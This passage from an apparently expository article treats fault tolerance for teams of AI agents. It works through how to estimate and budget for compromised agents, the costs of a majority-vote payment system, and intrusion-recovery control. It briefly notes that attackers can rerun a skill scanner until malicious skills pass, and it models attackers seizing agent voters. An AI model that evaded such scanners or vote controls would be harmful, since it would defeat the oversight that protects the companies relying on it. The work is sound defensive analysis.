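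Suppose a designer scans 10,000 agents after measuring the scanner's errors on 100 compromised and 500 honest agents. By the same formula, the estimate of 0.9 per cent has a 95 per cent confidence interval from below zero to 2.4 per cent. With 10,000 honest agents in the test instead of 500, the interval narrows to between 0.4 and 1.4 per cent.

The error rates must also hold for the agents the designer wants to count. A scanner that catches 87 per cent of last year's malicious skills may catch a much smaller share of this year's, because attackers can run the scanner themselves and keep changing a skill until it passes.

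### When nobody has found a compromise

Many designers will have no incidents to count, but a clean record still puts an upper limit on the compromise rate. If attackers compromise a fraction r of agents each month, the chance of seeing no compromise in N agent-months (one agent observed for one month is one agent-month) is (1 − r)ᴺ, which falls to 5 per cent when r is about 3/N. In a year, 250 agents provide 3,000 agent-months. If none was compromised, the monthly rate is below 3/3,000, or 0.1 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence.

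*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends this rule for medical trials that observed no side effects, but warns readers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them. Companies also miss some intrusions. In Mandiant's 2025 investigations, organisations found the first evidence themselves in only 52 per cent of cases, while outsiders told them in 34 per cent and the attackers told them in 14 per cent. If a company would notice only half of all compromises, its 3,000 agent-months count as only 1,500, and the bound rises to 0.2 per cent a month.

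The rule also assumes that agents are compromised independently. If one bad update would compromise all 250 agents together, the company has only 12 months of observations of that risk, not 3,000 agent-months. Twelve months without such an event are compatible with a risk of up to 22 per cent a month. Adding more copies of the same agent does not lower this bound, so a designer has to look at other companies' records or the supplier's own history.

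A designer can combine these methods. Suppose the company with 250 agents notices half of all compromises and worries about intruders who stay for four months, as in Mandiant's espionage cases. Multiplying its rate of at most 0.2 per cent a month by four months gives at most 0.8 per cent of agents compromised at one time. Rounding up to 1 per cent leaves a small margin.

### Choosing the number

If the share is 1 per cent, f̂ may need to be more than 1 per cent of the agents, because the actual number of failures is often higher than expected. For example, if one failure is expected among many independent machines, there is a 26 per cent chance of two or more. *Fault Tolerant Adaptive Parallel and Distributed Simulation through Functional Replication* (2018), which deals with simulations that run several copies of each component, suggests using enough copies to tolerate more than the expected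 number of failures.

A better rule compares the cost of protection with the loss it prevents. The designer picks the f̂ that minimises

cost of protection + loss from failure × P(f > f̂),

where P(f > f̂) is the chance that more agents are bad than the design allows for. In systems that average reports, the cost of protection includes the extra error from discarding honest ones. The rule slightly overstates the danger, because an attacker who controls enough agents may not use them.

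Suppose AI agents vote once a month on a batch of payments worth $1 million, and a trusted program counts the votes. Honest agents always vote correctly, so tolerating f̂ hostile voters requires 2f̂ + 1 voters. Each voter costs $100 a month and has a 1 per cent chance of being compromised at the time of the vote. If hostile voters have a majority, the company loses the $1 million.

The table gives the expected monthly cost, including losses, in three situations. In the first, voters are compromised independently. In the second, each supplier provides up to three voters, which are always compromised together. In the third, the beta factor is 10 per cent, so there is a 0.1 per cent chance that one event compromises the whole team.

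| f̂ | Voters | Independent | Groups of three | Beta factor of 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | $10,100 | $10,100 | $10,100 |
| 1 | 3 | $598 | $10,300 | $1,542 |
| 2 | 5 | $510 | $10,500 | $1,507 |
| 3 | 7 | $700 | $998 | $1,700 |
| 4 | 9 | $900 | $1,198 | $1,900 |

With independent voters, f̂ = 2 is the cheapest choice. With voters in groups of three, f̂ has to be at least 3, because otherwise one compromised supplier would control a majority. Three voters from three different suppliers would cost $598, which is still less than seven voters in groups of three.

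With a beta factor of 10 per cent, the best f̂ is again 2, but the expected cost is about three times as high as with independent voters. About $1,000 of the $1,507 expected cost comes from the event that compromises every voter at once, and adding voters doesn't reduce that part. Halving the risk of that event would be worth up to about $500 a month to the company. If voters were always compromised together, f̂ = 0 would be the best choice, because a single voter would be as safe as nine.

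For independent voters, the best f̂ is not very sensitive to the inputs. If the loss were $100 million instead of $1 million, it would rise only from 2 to 3. If the compromised share were 0.1 per cent, the best f̂ would fall to 1, and if the share were 10 per cent, it would rise to 5. A designer who knows the share only to within a factor of ten can therefore still rule out most values of f̂. An error about which agents are likely to be compromised together can be much more expensive. If the company assumes independence and buys five voters, but three come from one supplier and two from another, its expected cost is $10,500 instead of $510.

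### Why a measured rate may fail against an attacker

The calculation treats the number of bad agents as random, but an attacker can choose it. If the company has five voters, an attacker who knows this will try to compromise exactly three. The chance of three random compromises among five is about 1 in 100,000, but that probability doesn't apply to a deliberate attack.

Against such an attacker, the designer should compare the cost of an attack with the money it would bring in. Suppose it costs $100,000 to break into each voter. Taking over three of the five voters costs $300,000 and gains the attacker $1 million. To make the attack lose money, the company needs f̂ = 10, or 21 voters, about four times as many as the earlier calculation recommended. The attacker must then break into 11 voters, which costs $1.1 million.

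Past rates also reflect what attackers wanted in the past. Few people attack agents that handle only calendar entries, but the rate may jump once the same agents can move money. Qubic's share of Monero mining jumped similarly once it paid miners more. Attackers' methods can change just as much. Criminals who break into a network often pass their access on to another group, and Kutscher reports that the median time before they did so fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025.

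Finally, expected loss, which averages over many months, is a poor guide when a failure could kill people or destroy the company, because the company may not survive the first bad month. As with flight computers, a designer cannot show from experience that such a failure is rare enough. By the rule for clean records, showing that a failure happens less than once in a billion hours would take three billion hours without one, or about 340,000 years of running a single system.

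These are good reasons to distrust a low f̂, particularly when attackers can profit and the designer cannot limit the loss, but they do not show that the largest possible f̂ is right. The teams of five and of 21 both tolerate as many hostile voters as a majority vote allows. The larger team is harder to attack only if each additional break-in takes extra effort, which is doubtful if all 21 voters run the same software. Patching may come too late, since by Kutscher's figures attackers now exploit new flaws an average of seven days before a patch is available.

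The company's budget is limited too, so money spent on extra voters cannot go to detection or separate suppliers. A loss with no upper limit would justify any expense, so it cannot help a designer choose between 21 voters and 201. Limiting the loss directly may be cheaper. If the agents can release only $100,000 a month without a person's approval, breaking into three voters at $100,000 each no longer pays.

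A system can also let its users make different assumptions. In *Flexible Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (2019), each client decides how many servers must confirm a transaction before it accepts the result. Suppose the servers require 70 per cent of the votes, and messages may be delayed for an unknown time. A client that also waits for 70 per cent is safe from conflicting results if fewer than 40 per cent of servers misbehave, and it can continue while up to 30 per cent are silent. Waiting for 80 per cent keeps the client safe if fewer than 50 per cent misbehave, but it stalls if more than 20 per cent are silent. A bank could wait for 80 per cent and a coffee shop for 70 per cent while using the same servers.

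### Systems that adjust as evidence arrives

A designer can also change the protection while the system runs. *Intrusion Tolerance for Networked Systems through Two-Level Feedback Control* (Hammar and Stadler, 2024) describes a system called TOLERANCE that decides when to restore a server and when to add one. Each server has a controller that estimates the probability that an attacker has taken over the server, and updates the estimate as security alerts arrive.

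Suppose the estimated probability that a server is compromised starts at 1 per cent, and an alert is ten times as likely on a compromised server as on a healthy one. One alert raises the probability to 9 per cent, a second to 50 per cent and a third to 91 per cent. Hammar and Stadler prove that, under fairly mild conditions, the best policy is to restore the server once this probability passes a threshold. The threshold rises as the next scheduled restoration approaches, because waiting then does less harm.

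A central controller adds up the estimates to get the expected number of healthy servers, and adds a server when this number falls too low. The system needs 2f̂ + 1 + k servers, where k is the number that may be being restored at once, instead of the usual 3f̂ + 1, because Hammar and Stadler assume that an attacker can take over a server's application but not the protected part that runs the controller.

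They tested TOLERANCE against ten kinds of intrusion, in steps of one minute. Availability is the share of time in which no more than f̂ servers were compromised or down. For systems that started with three servers, the results were:

| Strategy | Availability | Average time until restoration starts |
|---|---|---|
| No restoration | 8% | never restored |
| Every 25 minutes | 93% | 8.6 minutes |
| Every 15 minutes | 97% | 6.1 minutes |
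| TOLERANCE | 99% | 1.4 minutes |

Without restoration, starting with nine servers instead of three raised availability only from 8 to 17 per cent. In this experiment, removing intruders helped far more than adding servers. Part of TOLERANCE's advantage came from restoring servers more often than the fixed schedules did, in 9 per cent of the steps compared with 6.5 per cent for the 15-minute schedule.

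Faster removal also lowers the f̂ that a designer needs. In the payment example, removing intruders ten times faster would reduce the compromised share from 1 to 0.1 per cent. The best f̂ for independent voters would then be 1, and the expected monthly cost would fall from $510 to $303. Faster removal is therefore worth up to $207 a month to that company, and more if it also makes it harder for an attacker to control several voters at once.

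However, the experiment made detection relatively easy, because several of the attacks guessed passwords by brute force, which tends to set off many alerts. In Mandiant's cases, the intruders who stay for months often use real passwords and attack devices without security software, so the controller would have little evidence of them. Mandiant also found attackers targeting virtualisation software, which lets one machine run several isolated systems. TOLERANCE relies on that software to keep its controllers out of an attacker's reach.

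Hammar and Stadler acknowledge that the system depends on an accurate detector, and warn that an attacker could set off false alerts to make the system restore healthy servers repeatedly. Their model assumes that servers fall independently, which they justify by using different software in different places. They tested attackers who behaved at random after breaking in, and concluded that defending against ones who exploit the controller would require game theory. *Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems* (Hammar, 2024) models the same system as a game against an attacker. *Hierarchical Agentic Incident Response with Digital-Twin-Validated Attack Inference* (2026) uses similar running estimates to decide which part of a damaged network to restore first.

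Because alerts can fail, TOLERANCE can also restore every server on a fixed schedule. If a company restores each agent every 30 days, an intruder who sets off no alerts stays for 15 days on average instead of 122. At one new compromise per 100 agents a year, that lowers the share of agents that are compromised from 0.33 to 0.04 per cent. The gain lasts only if the intruder cannot return the same way, so TOLERANCE replaces each restored server's software with one of ten versions, picked at random.
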